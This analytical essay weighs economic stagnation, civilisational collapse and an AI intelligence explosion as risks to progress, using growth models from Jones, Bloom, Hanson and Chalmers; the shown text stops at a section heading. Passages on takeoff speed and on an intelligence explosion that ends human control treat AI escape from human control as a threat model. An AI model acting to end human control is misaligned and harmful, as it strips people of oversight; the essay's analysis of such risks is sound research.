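# Stagnation, self-inflicted collapse or an intelligence explosion: which is the greater risk to technological progress

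## What the question compares

Technological progress is the growth in what people or machines can make and do. Economists and engineers track it with proxies such as productivity, the amount of computing a dollar buys, or the performance of artificial intelligence (AI) systems on tests. Writers on the long-term future disagree about what endangers it most. Some expect it to stagnate because new ideas get harder to find, or because voters and regulators turn against it. Some fear a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that would destroy industrial civilisation. Others worry that AI systems will take over the research that improves AI and advance too fast for anyone to steer.

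*Why safety is not safe* (2009), an essay by a user named rwallace on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and its errors, is an early statement of the dispute. It opens with a story set in 3009. A librarian travelling by horse-drawn cart has read an old book about cities in the sky and voyages to the stars, and wants to know what became of the people who wrote it. He finds no trace of an apocalypse and dies without an answer. Humanity dies out long afterwards, still on Earth.

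The story has no villain, and rwallace thought human minds handle such stories badly. Our ancestors could do something about a leopard or an enemy tribesman but almost nothing about malaria or old age, so natural selection favoured alertness to violence. As a result, "the dangers of progress are vivid even when imaginary", while people barely notice the dangers of going without it. rwallace's historical example was China's ocean-going fleets, which had vanished by the sixteenth century for reasons historians still dispute. Europe carried on after China stopped, but a globalised civilisation may have no such outsider to take over from it. rwallace therefore concluded that the present chance to spread beyond Earth may be lost for good while people argue about safety.

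The point about bias is plausible, but it concerns only which dangers people are apt to underrate, not how large those dangers are, and a vivid danger may also be a big one. One commenter made roughly this reply, arguing that if a hard takeoff is coming, meaning a sudden leap from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, then getting the first such system right matters more than anything else. If the future holds ordinary space colonisation and negligible danger from AI or other new technologies, speed matters most. Which future is coming is "largely an empirical issue" that siding with safety or technology does not settle. In another reply, a commenter granted this but doubted that any forecasting method could confirm or refute rwallace's view, and a third reply recommended preparing for several outcomes at once.

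Another commenter suggested checking how dangerous a technology is before rushing to develop it. Holding back a particular technology might slightly raise the risk of stagnation but greatly lower the risk from that technology. I think this is the most useful remark in the thread, because rwallace's essay treats "progress" as one thing that a society either has or lacks.

### Vinge's futures without a singularity

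Two years earlier, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had asked what the world would look like if AI never took off. He called this takeoff the technological singularity, the point at which people create, or become, beings that surpass humans in every intellectual and creative respect. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), a talk to the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, he supposed that programmers never learn to write the necessary software.

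In Vinge's scenario, large software projects fail more and more spectacularly. Nobody can put faster chips to use, so buyers lose interest, manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip) stops holding even though chips haven't reached a physical limit. Materials science then stalls because it lacks new computers. Vinge called this period the Age of Failed Dreams. The first step now looks wrong, since software that learns from data does much of what he imagined programmers would never manage. But the later steps could still follow if a financial crash or a legal ban destroyed the demand for better chips.

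Vinge described three scenarios that could follow. In "A Return to MADness", named after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, environmental stress drives states back into nuclear confrontation. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary of his talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007), one "bad afternoon" then sends humanity back to the Stone Age, and it dwindles to extinction. In "The Golden Age", population settles at around three billion, education spreads, and a long peaceful ascent begins. "The Wheel of Time" is a series of disasters and recoveries whose size and length nobody can estimate. In his slides, Vinge called the Wheel much more plausible than the Golden Age, and the Long Now Foundation reported that he thought it the most probable of the three.

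Vinge did not forecast any of this. He still regarded the singularity as "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for our near future", which leaves open whether he thought a catastrophe was more likely. His scheme also makes stagnation and collapse hard to separate, because a civilisation whose technology has stalled still has its warheads and environmental problems but lacks the inventions that might have relieved them.

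### The outcomes and their boundaries

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, preferred the term "technological development" to "progress", because "progress" suggests approval and greater capability does not necessarily make things better. The definition at the start of this report counts even a deadlier nerve gas as progress.

Stagnation is a long period in which progress across the whole economy is close to zero while civilisation stays intact. A sectoral halt stops one technology or industry while the rest continue. Self-inflicted collapse is the loss of industrial civilisation through human action. Backlash is public, political or regulatory opposition strong enough to slow or stop a technology. It is a cause rather than an end state, and would normally produce a sectoral halt. Only a very broad and persistent backlash could produce stagnation.

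An intelligence explosion is very rapid growth in AI ability caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the phrase in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design even better machines. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, the philosopher Will MacAskill used the term more loosely for any very rapid increase in AI capability, which would include one caused by a burst of company spending on chips. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI, whatever the cause. It is fast if it takes months and slow if it takes many years.

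Under these definitions, a government ban on cloning livestock would be a sectoral halt caused by backlash, since computing and medicine would carry on. Classification is harder when many other technologies depend on the banned one. *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* (2025), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a future without advanced AI would be perpetually stagnant, since the scientific and coordination problems ahead far exceed present human abilities. If so, a permanent ban on advanced AI would start as a sectoral halt but eventually lead to stagnation.

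Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture counts against the forum essay's conclusion. Under the conjecture, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, by a roundabout route if necessary, as long as scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease. A ban on one line of research would then mostly cause delay. The essay's conclusion holds only if the ban never lapses and nothing can substitute for the banned AI, and its author asserts the second condition more than shows it.

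In a ten-year recession, output falls and factories stand idle, but the knowledge of how to run them survives and laboratories may go on inventing. Productivity statistics for the decade might still look just like stagnation, because productivity is a flawed proxy for technological progress. Even if invention did stop, ten years is short compared with two centuries of industrial growth.

If a war destroyed the world's leading chip factories but left farms, power grids and universities working, AI hardware would stop improving. This would be a sectoral halt, though a violent and self-inflicted one. It would become a collapse only if the fighting or its aftermath also stopped the farms and grids from working. The war would also be what the philosopher David Chalmers calls a defeater, anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create more intelligent ones.

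### Bostrom's classes of existential risk

Some of these outcomes could be permanent, and there is a standard vocabulary for those. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) defined an existential risk as one that could either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or drastically and permanently destroy its potential for desirable development. He classified these risks by how they relate to technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the maximum feasible. The table lists his four classes, but the matches in the last column are not his.

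| Bostrom's class | What happens | Outcomes that could lead there |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | The worst forms of self-inflicted collapse |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity, through unrecovered collapse, a plateau or recurrent collapse | Stagnation, collapse, or a backlash that never ends |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that is dismal and beyond repair | An intelligence explosion that ends human control |
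| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them | None directly |

Bostrom's "permanent stagnation" is broader than stagnation as defined above because it includes a civilisation that collapses and never recovers. It would also include Vinge's Wheel of Time if the cycle continued for ever. Bostrom used "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth, including machines. In his scheme, a machine civilisation that killed every human being and went on to master nature would not count as human extinction. It would count as a flawed realisation if its future held little of value. One of his examples of a flawed realisation is a rich and capable world of machines that have no conscious experience.

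Technological progress would be hard to stop permanently. In a 2023 interview with the online magazine UnHerd, Bostrom said that many collapses would not be existential catastrophes, because another civilisation might rise hundreds or thousands of years later. A deliberate stop would also be hard to make permanent. Bostrom wrote in 2009 that enough people would have to turn against what looks like an inexorable process, and that their refusal would have to bind every country and every underground movement for tens of thousands of years or more. The means of enforcement, perhaps total surveillance or mind control, would also have to leave the human condition otherwise much as it is. He did not think this likely. By the time of the UnHerd interview, however, he had begun to worry about a "permafrost" in which AI becomes so stigmatised that nobody ever develops it. He still thought this unlikely,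 but less so than a year before.

### What makes one risk greater than another

A risk may be greater because it is likelier, because its effects last longer, because it does more harm while it lasts, or because people could do more to prevent it. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, offer terms for the last three. Significance is the average value of a state of affairs per unit of time, persistence is how long it lasts, and contingency is how far it depends on a particular decision. Putting probability together with the first two gives a simple formula:

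expected loss = probability × loss per year × number of years

A less likely outcome can still have the larger expected loss, as some invented figures show. Suppose stagnation has a 40 per cent chance of happening and would last a hundred years, while a permanent loss of human control over AI has a 2 per cent chance and would last a million years. If each destroys one unit of value a year, the expected losses are 40 units for stagnation and 20,000 for loss of control. Loss of control is then twenty times less likely but five hundred times worse in expectation. If only the next hundred years count, the expected losses are 40 and 2. Loss of control ranks as worse only because it is assumed to last so long, so claims of permanence need the most scrutiny.

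Contingency, or how much an action would change the outcome, can change the ranking of the risks again. If one company gives up AI research and its rivals continue, its decision does little to reduce the danger, however serious. It may be better to work on a smaller risk that a treaty or a vaccine stockpile would remove.

The size of a harm also depends on whose lives are counted. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considered only people now alive and came close to rwallace's old position. He argued that going without superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is not a safe baseline, because 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. He compared building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejected the comparison with Russian roulette. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead*, called the paper an argument for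 AI accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Part of their disagreement may be about whose lives to count. Bostrom left future generations for later work, but noted that counting them could in theory justify even very long delays if these lower existential risk.

"Risk to progress" can mean a risk that progress will stop or slow, or a risk to people from progress itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, and with it a rapid run of decisions that are hard to reverse, for instance over new weapons of mass destruction. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect something similar even if AI does not improve itself and the supply of computing stops growing, such as a century's progress in a decade once AI meaningfully substitutes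 for human researchers. None of this threatens progress in the first sense. An intelligence explosion that ended human control would threaten people, but it might speed technology up further, with machines doing the inventing. The exception is that an explosion could end progress by completing it, because a civilisation at technological maturity has little left to discover.

If progress is read literally, stagnation or collapse is almost by definition the greater risk, even before considering the evidence. Few people who fear an intelligence explosion would accept that answer. Neither should rwallace, who wanted technology so that human love and laughter might last as long as the stars. On a wider reading, progress means growth in capability that people direct and benefit from, so losing control of that capability threatens progress, as does losing the capability itself. The choice of reading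 also affects how policies are judged. A legal halt to training more capable AI is clearly a loss to progress in the literal sense, but on the wider reading it could be a gain, depending on how likely the loss of control is and how long the halt would last.

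## How progress could run down without being stopped

Technological progress could fade even if no government forbids it and no war interrupts it. Some economists take this possibility seriously because each advance seems to need more research than the one before, and the number of people who could do that research may soon stop rising. Progress need not slow while the research workforce grows fast enough to make up for the increasing difficulty, but it would start to slow once the workforce stopped growing.

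### Research that buys less growth

Many theories of economic growth assume that a constant number of researchers can keep an economy growing at a constant percentage rate. Bloom, Jones and colleagues tested that assumption in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2017 working paper that the *American Economic Review* published in 2020. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of whatever researchers are trying to improve, divided by the number of researchers working on it. To estimate that number, they divided spending on research and development by the average earnings of male graduates, so that a pay rise would not count as extra research.

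Moore's law was the economists' best example. The density of components on computer chips had grown by about 35 per cent a year since 1971. Between then and 2014, the research effort of the main chip firms and their equipment suppliers rose 18-fold. The rate of growth stayed the same, so research productivity fell by an average of 6.8 per cent a year. Across the industry, the fall was between 8-fold and 26-fold, depending on which spending the economists counted.

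For the United States as a whole, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measured growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. Since the 1930s research effort had risen 23-fold, while research productivity, the growth per unit of that effort, had fallen 41-fold, halving about every 13 years. Most of that fall reflects the extra effort, because growth in total factor productivity had dropped by less than half but would have had to rise 23-fold to keep research productivity constant.

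Research productivity fell for corn, soybeans and wheat, and in more than 85 per cent of the firms in the sample, but rose on one of two measures for cotton. It can also rise in a field before it falls. In breast cancer research, the years of life saved per clinical trial increased considerably in the decade before 1985. Each trial in the mid-1980s was associated with about 16 years of life saved per 100,000 people, but by 2006 the figure was less than one.

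*Should-Read*, a commentary from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, questioned why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. A plant breeder who raises a yield from 100 bushels to 102 has achieved 2 per cent growth. The next breeder, starting from 200 bushels, has to add four to match that, though adding two may be just as large a discovery. Bloom and colleagues partly conceded the point, writing that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title. They also named causes other than a shortage of easy discoveries. Established firms may do more research to defend their market position, and governments may have neglected basic science. Policy could reverse either, so the 41-fold fall does not measure how far easy discoveries have run out.

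### The ideas equation

A short equation connects these findings to the future of growth:

g = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, g is its yearly growth rate, S is research effort and α is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is less than 1, some of the extra researchers repeat what others are doing. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. When β is zero, earlier advances do not make the next percentage gain any harder.

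For g to stay constant, the right-hand side must stay constant too. S^λ must therefore grow exactly as fast as A^β. The growth rate of S^λ is λ times the growth of S, and the growth rate of A^β is β times g. Setting the two equal gives the rate of steady growth:

g = λ × (growth of S) / β

Steady progress thus needs research effort that never stops growing. Bloom and colleagues compared this to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, where Alice has to run to stay in the same place. They put β at about 3.4 for the American economy and only 0.2 for computer chips. Chips therefore have much milder diminishing returns than the economy as a whole. Their research productivity has still fallen faster, because demand for better chips drew in researchers so quickly. With effort growing at nearly 7 per cent a year and β at 0.2, the formula gives growth of about 35 per cent a year, the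 rate of Moore's law.

Much of the past growth in research effort came from changes that cannot continue for ever. A country can send more of its young people to university or put a larger share of its workers into research, but neither share can pass 100 per cent. *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, a post on the blog For Our Posterity, highlights a growth-accounting exercise in which temporary changes of this kind account for about 1.7 percentage points of the American economy's 2 per cent annual growth since the 1950s. Once they ran out, only about 0.3 points would remain. But the post also notes that poverty in China and India and barriers against women have kept many talented people out of research. Bringing such people in could keep research effort growing for decades even if the world's population stopped growing.

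Suppose S stops growing but does not fall, and that technology's growth rate today, g₀, is 1 per cent, with λ = 1 and β = 3. Growth halves to 0.5 per cent after about 33 years and drops to 0.25 per cent after a century. Technology keeps improving without limit, but it takes about 233 years to double and more than 33,000 years to reach ten times its present level. Long before then, growth would be close enough to zero to count as stagnation.

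### When the number of researchers falls

The world's population may shrink instead of levelling off. The Niskanen Center's *The Global Fertility Collapse* reports that the average number of children per woman fell from more than five in 1965 to 2.3. A population needs slightly more than two to replace itself. United Nations figures from 2019, collected by the economist Charles Jones, put the average below that level in many rich countries, including the United States (1.8), Japan (1.4), and Italy and Spain (both 1.3).

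Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, asked what happens to the ideas equation if these figures spread to the whole world. He let the population, and research effort with it, shrink at a constant yearly rate η (eta). Technology then approaches a ceiling:

ceiling = today's level × (1 + βg₀/(λη))^(1/β)

The reason is easiest to see with λ = 1. A workforce that shrinks by 1 per cent a year for ever does only as much research in total as today's workforce would do in 100 years, and that finite amount of research produces only finite progress. With g₀ and η both at 1 per cent and β at 3, the bracket is 1 + 3 = 4. Its cube root is about 1.59, so technology never gets more than about 59 per cent above today's level.

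The table uses the same values of g₀, λ and β for other paths of research effort. It gives levels of technology as multiples of today's.

| Research effort | Technology after 100 years | Technology in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 3% a year | 2.72 | No ceiling, growth stays at 1% |
| Stays constant | 1.59 | No ceiling, growth fades |
| Falls 0.5% a year | 1.50 | 1.91 |
| Falls 1% a year | 1.43 | 1.59 |
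| Falls 2% a year | 1.32 | 1.36 |

Over the next century, going from 3 per cent growth in the research workforce to no growth reduces technological progress far more than going from no growth to a shrinking workforce. A forecast of slower progress therefore doesn't depend on the more speculative demographic projections, though a forecast that progress will reach a ceiling does.

The ceiling also depends on the exponents. In a version Jones tried with more duplicated research (λ = 3/4 and β = 2), the ceiling is about 90 per cent above today's level. If ideas do not get harder to find (β = 0), it is 170 per cent above. By his figures, technology would take 85 to 133 years to get halfway to the ceiling in the two versions with β above zero. Those times fit a population falling by half a per cent a year. If it fell by 1 per cent a year, the formula gives roughly 49 to 73 years, so the slowdown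 would arrive within a lifetime.

### Hanson's deadline

The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar conclusion from the size of the economy in *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He wrote that innovation gets harder as people use up the easiest ideas, but that a richer and more knowledgeable world is better at finding new ones. Because growth has been roughly exponential for a long time, he inferred that these two effects balance and that the rate of innovation follows the size of the economy. An economy that shrank to half its peak would then innovate at no more than half its peak rate. Firms would also give up methods that pay only at large scale, and would patch ageing systems they once would have replaced.

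Hanson wrote that innovation "grinds to a halt" in such an economy. A commenter objected that it would only slow down, since the people who remain would still have ideas. The commenter is right that innovation would continue in any particular year, but the yearly additions shrink so fast that their sum stays finite, so Hanson is right about the long run.

In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* he estimated that sum. Suppose the economy has been doubling every D years and then starts to halve every H years. Its total output from then on is finite, and an economy that had kept growing would produce the same amount in T years, where

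T = D × log₂(1 + H/D)

Hanson set D at 24 years and assumed that decline begins in 30 years. An average of about 1.5 children per woman would halve the population every 60 years, which makes T about 43 years. Adding the 30 years before decline, the world could expect 73 more years' worth of innovation at the familiar pace, followed by a pause of perhaps many centuries. Other assumptions about fertility gave totals between 58 and 92 years.

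These figures add little independent support for Jones, because the two calculations are nearly the same. In the worked example above, research effort must have been growing at 3 per cent a year to produce 1 per cent growth in technology. An economy that doubles every 24 years also grows at about 3 per cent. If Hanson's economy then shrinks by 1 per cent a year, T is 47 years, and Jones's ceiling of 59 per cent equals 46 years of growth at today's pace. Both results assume that research output depends on the number of people or the size of the economy, and that nothing else offsets a decline in either.

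One of Hanson's readers challenged that assumption, arguing that historically innovation made population growth possible more than the reverse. With much better institutions, the reader suggested, innovators might achieve more than today's do even in a world with a tenth of the people. Hanson answered that firms and governments have long tried to promote innovation locally without much success. That record is a reason to doubt quick fixes, but it is weaker evidence about what societies might manage over several centuries of decline, when they would have a strong motive to try.

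### How long a stagnation could last

MacAskill made stagnation a long-term concern in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). His premise is that "additional progress becomes harder the more progress one has already made" (quoted in Bella Caledonia's *Thinking of Tomorrow from Today*, 2022). A Happier World, a video channel that summarised the chapter, gives a conservative estimate that each doubling of technology takes four times as much research as the last. That corresponds to β = 2 in the ideas equation. If one doubling took a constant workforce ten years, the next three would take 40, 160 and 640 years.

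According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of his work, MacAskill also feared a vicious circle. While an economy grows, people will make sacrifices because they expect to have more later. Once growth slows, they guard what they have and fight over who gets what, which slows growth further and could keep it low for millennia. Like the stalled civilisation in Vinge's scenarios, humanity would keep its weapons but lack new defences against them. A Happier World makes the same point about resources, arguing that a world stuck with 1920s technology would have run out of fossil fuels and collapsed.

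How likely all this is depends heavily on the growth models. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* complained that MacAskill treats stagnation as inevitable while relying on Jones's work, a dressed-up version of a standard growth model that leaves considerable uncertainty. The complaint is fair about the size and date of the slowdown. We can use the equation to work out what follows if research effort stops growing, but not to predict whether it will, and MacAskill himself thought AI might prevent that.

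The claim that stagnation could last for millennia is weaker. As MacAskill recognised, a single society that starts growing again can end a worldwide stagnation, because it can outgrow other societies or they can copy its inventions. Science in the Islamic world slowed from the twelfth century, and living standards in ancient Greece levelled off after 300 BC, but invention continued elsewhere. Stagnation today would last only if every society stayed stagnant at the same time.

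In the version of Jones's model where families choose how many children to have, a society that waits too long to encourage births can get stuck, so that even the best policy no longer restores growth. But the model has one population with one set of preferences, and the world has many. Jones mentioned Israel's ultra-Orthodox community, which has had more than seven children per woman in recent decades, as a high-fertility group whose share of the population is growing. A group of one million that doubled every 25 years would pass one billion in 250 years. To revive technological progress, it would have to keep its birth rate as it grew richer, which few groups have done, and enough of its members would have to take up research. Both conditions may well fail over one century, but it is harder to believe that they would fail for every group in every century for thousands of years.

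### Whether AI can replace the missing researchers

The research effort in the ideas equation need not come from people. If AI systems could do everything a researcher does, S would depend on the supply of computing instead of the birth rate, and the ceiling would disappear. In the worked example, S would need to grow by only 3 per cent a year to keep technology growing at 1 per cent. It could grow far faster if AI systems also improved AI. Clancy considers this possibility in *What if we could automate invention?*, also in the context of science getting harder and population growth slowing.

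Partial replacement helps much less. Suppose people must still do a tenth of the work in every research project, and AI does the rest instantly and for free. Each researcher can then finish ten times as many projects, but the number of researchers still falls by 1 per cent a year. In the formula, with λ still at 1, this tenfold increase in research effort raises today's growth rate from 1 to 10 per cent. The ceiling becomes the cube root of 31, or 3.14, times today's level. Progress would be very fast for a few decades and would then run down as before. Sustaining 1 per cent growth indefinitely would require the human work in each project to keep falling by about 4 per cent a year, halving every 17 years.

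In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) describe the same contest as a race between innovations and bottlenecks, which are obstacles that hold up work in other fields until someone removes them. If bottlenecks grow faster than innovations, the world stagnates. If the two keep pace, growth is steady. If innovations pull ahead, each one makes the next easier and growth accelerates towards a singularity. The scheme has no numbers, so it cannot predict which of these will happen. Fisher and Severini use it to argue that people who disagree about AI's effects often disagree more about the course of history than about the technology.

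The ideas equation has a single level of technology, but a real economy has many industries that depend on one another. Better car software, for example, is of limited use if batteries do not improve. Fisher and Severini cite work by the economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Christina Patterson suggesting that slow innovation in a few industries helps explain the recent productivity slowdown in rich countries. AI could therefore speed up most fields of research but have only a modest effect on the whole economy if the slow fields supply something the others need.

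Fisher and Severini also report two doubts about AI as a researcher. Acemoglu argued that systems trained on human behaviour will copy people instead of surpassing them, at least in work such as management or design, where success is hard to measure. Other researchers have found that models trained on the output of earlier models can degrade (model collapse). Neither doubt holds where a machine can test its own attempts. Programs that learned Go by playing against themselves beat every human player years ago, and in mathematics and programming AI systems now go well beyond the examples people gave them. Acemoglu's doubt is stronger in fields where results take years to show or experts disagree about what a good result is.

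Even if AI produced ideas much faster, testing and using them would still take time. An AI system might propose a thousand promising drugs in a day, but a trial that measures five-year survival still takes five years after the patients are recruited. People would also have to wait for chip factories to be built and new crops to grow. Approval and safety rules add further delay, though they are easier to change than the length of a growing season. Good simulations could replace some experiments, but researchers would first have to run enough real experiments to know when to trust the simulations.

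A past forecast gives some reason for caution about calling any such limit final. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted an S-shaped curve, which rises quickly and then levels off, to the spread of the internet and expected the share of people using it to settle at about 72 per cent. Fisher and Severini note that the share in the United States has since reached about 92 per cent and is still rising.

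Hanson made cheap human-level AI the main exception to his forecast, but in *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It* he called its arrival before the pause an "off chance". The speed of AI progress since then makes that look much too pessimistic, especially since his deadline is more than half a century away. His condition is demanding, though, because in his model machines must be cheap enough to replace disappearing workers throughout the economy, including nurses and builders as well as scientists. MacAskill's attention has moved from stagnation to the opposite danger. On the 80,000 Hours podcast he said that humanity was "careening towards" a society of people and trillions of AI beings, and that he had no clue what a good one would look like.

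## The case for a sudden intelligence explosion

AI that can do research would free progress from the limited supply of human researchers. Progress might also accelerate, because each improvement in such AI would add to the research capacity available for the next one. Good described this loop in 1965 and thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine surpassed people at designing machines.

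Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. A machine cleverer than its designers could presumably design a better machine than they could, but his reasoning doesn't establish how much better it would be or how long the work would take. If each machine were 1 per cent better than the last and took twice as long to design, progress would soon become very slow.

### Chalmers's version

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument so that critics would have to name the step they reject. He distinguished three levels of machine. AI is at least as intelligent as an average person, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument then runs:

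1. AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
2. If AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers rested the first premise mainly on brain emulation, a computer simulation detailed enough to reproduce how a brain behaves. If the brain is a machine and computers will eventually be able to simulate it, people could build AI without first understanding intelligence. He put the chance of human-level AI by 2100 at somewhat over one half, and would have been surprised to see it within three decades. Developers have since trained networks on data instead, and have progressed much faster than he expected.

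The second premise requires only that the method that produced AI can be extended a little, for instance with a larger training run. Extending it should produce AI+.

The argument depends most on its third premise. Chalmers supported it with a proportionality thesis, that more intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that the gains might shrink. If a machine scores 100 on some scale and later generations add 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, no machine will ever pass 120. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered that his definitions rule this out because they require each generation to beat the last by at least some fixed amount. This settles McDermott's formal point, but Chalmers acknowledged that it leaves open whether anyone could build such a series of machines.

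Even a guaranteed minimum gain would not make the explosion sudden. Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He chose these periods to be cautious and thought "within years" was a reasonable guess for the later steps. But his conclusion would still be true if AI++ arrived thirty years after AI+, which would be a slow takeoff.

He used "speed explosion" for the separate idea that faster computers would speed up the machines designing them. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of work, as experienced by the designers. Once the designers are computers, the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one and the third takes six months, so the whole infinite series fits into four years. The argument is weak where it assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of work. Bloom and colleagues found that the chip industry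 needed ever more research just to keep the doublings coming at a steady rate.

### Disasters, disinclination and active prevention

Chalmers's defeaters stop intelligent systems from using an ability they have. They come in three kinds: disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A war that destroyed the leading chip factories would be a disaster. Disinclination means that those who could build the next system do not want to. A company might stop at AI+ because it fears what comes after, or an AI system might decline to build its own replacement. Active prevention means that someone else stops a willing builder, by law or by force.

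Chalmers did not count every obstacle as a defeater, because the conclusion would then mean little more than that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it. If machines above a certain level of intelligence were impossible to design, for example, the third premise would be false.

People who expect civilisation to wreck itself, or voters to ban advanced AI, can therefore accept all three premises and still doubt that superintelligence will ever exist. The philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that disease, environmental destruction or weapons might wipe out humanity first. Chalmers answered "Perhaps so, perhaps not", and accepted a conclusion that holds only if no such thing happens. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of Chalmers's argument but sees a 60 per cent chance of a lasting defeater should put the chance of superintelligence at about 36 per cent.

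People who expect stagnation have a harder time agreeing with Chalmers. If ideas get harder to find faster than AI can add researchers, AI lacks the ability to keep improving, and the third premise fails. Shortages of chips or electricity are difficult to classify, because Chalmers conceded that a lack of resources could count either as a defeater or as a sign that the ability was never there.

### When the loop speeds up

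The ideas equation can supply the speeds that Good and Chalmers left out. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research labour a fixed stock of chips provides. Suppose AI does all the research. Research effort S is then compute, C, multiplied by A, and the equation becomes:

g = α × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

With compute fixed, growth can change only because A changes. A higher A provides more research labour, which raises growth through λ, but it also means that developers have used up the easier improvements, which lowers growth through β. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if the ratio r = λ/β exceeds 1. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, derives the same threshold but defines r as 1 + λ − β.

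Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. With λ = 1, an r of 1.25 gives β = 0.8 and a factor of 2^(−0.2), so each doubling takes about 13 per cent less time than the last. An r of 0.8 gives β = 1.25 and a factor of 2^0.25, so each doubling takes about 19 per cent more time. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

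| r | β | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 19% longer | 12.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | The same | 5 years |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 13% shorter | 2.9 years |
| 2 | 0.5 | 29% shorter | 1.7 years |

Nobody can yet measure r directly, because no company has handed all its research to AI. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried to estimate it by comparing past gains in software efficiency with the growth in research effort behind them, and they thought it could well be above 1. Estimates from other fields suggest how wide the range might be. With λ at 1, Bloom and colleagues' figure for computer chips (β = 0.2) gives an r of 5, while their figure for the American economy (β above 3) gives about 0.3. If AI software behaved like the American economy, each doubling would take more than four times as long as the last.

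Later work has done little to narrow this uncertainty. In a July note, two researchers at METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, described a model of the loop that they had built with seven other economists. They called its estimates "very loose" and a first draft. They were least sure how much a more capable AI model speeds up the search for better algorithms, which is the relationship that matters most here.

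Ord points out that a rise in A in the equation means more AI labour of the same quality, so the model describes an explosion of labour rather than intelligence. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors cleverer.

### Diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, objected to the growth assumptions behind all such arguments. An intelligence explosion requires growth to accelerate for long enough to leave people far behind. Thorstad thought this unlikely because good ideas get harder to find, a single slow step can hold up all the others, and resources run short. Intelligence may also rise much more slowly than the computing power put into it.

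The equation already includes the first of these difficulties, that ideas get harder to find, as β. An explosion is still possible if they get harder to find more slowly than AI labour grows. Thorstad's requirement that the acceleration be sustained is a stronger objection, because r may change. It could start at 1.25 and fall below 1 once researchers had found the best algorithms, and the explosion would then die down.

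It might still do a great deal first. In the example above, five doublings at r = 1.25 take just under two years and multiply the supply of research labour by 32. A company with the equivalent of 10,000 researchers would then have the equivalent of 320,000, without buying more chips. Whether that would be dangerous depends on what so much labour could achieve, but a government would have had little time to react.

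rwallace, whose essay on safety warned of stagnation, raised a related objection in a 2010 LessWrong post, *The Curve of Capability*. By his account, each equal gain in capability needs a doubling of whatever goes into it. Going from 1,000 chips to 2,000 then brings no more than going from one chip to two did. An AI that improved itself would have to find ever larger inputs for the same step forward.

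The objection is about how much each step requires, but an explosion depends on how quickly the steps come. If the doublings arrive after six months, then five, then four, capability rises faster and faster even though every step still takes a doubling. The choice of scale also matters. Ord notes that chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the usual rating for players. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which 400 more points multiply the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so the same record shows exponential improvement in the odds of winning. rwallace's curve limits an explosion only if an AI system's power in the world depends on the steps rather than on the quantity that doubles.

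Another answer to rwallace is that better algorithms can bring sudden jumps. If a new method did on one chip what used to take 32, the developer would gain five of rwallace's steps at once. This is a good reason not to expect a smooth curve, but it is a poor argument for an explosion, because progress can then continue at the old rate after one lucky discovery. For an explosion, the systems that benefit from one jump must also find the next one sooner.

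### Chips, experiments and the length of a cycle

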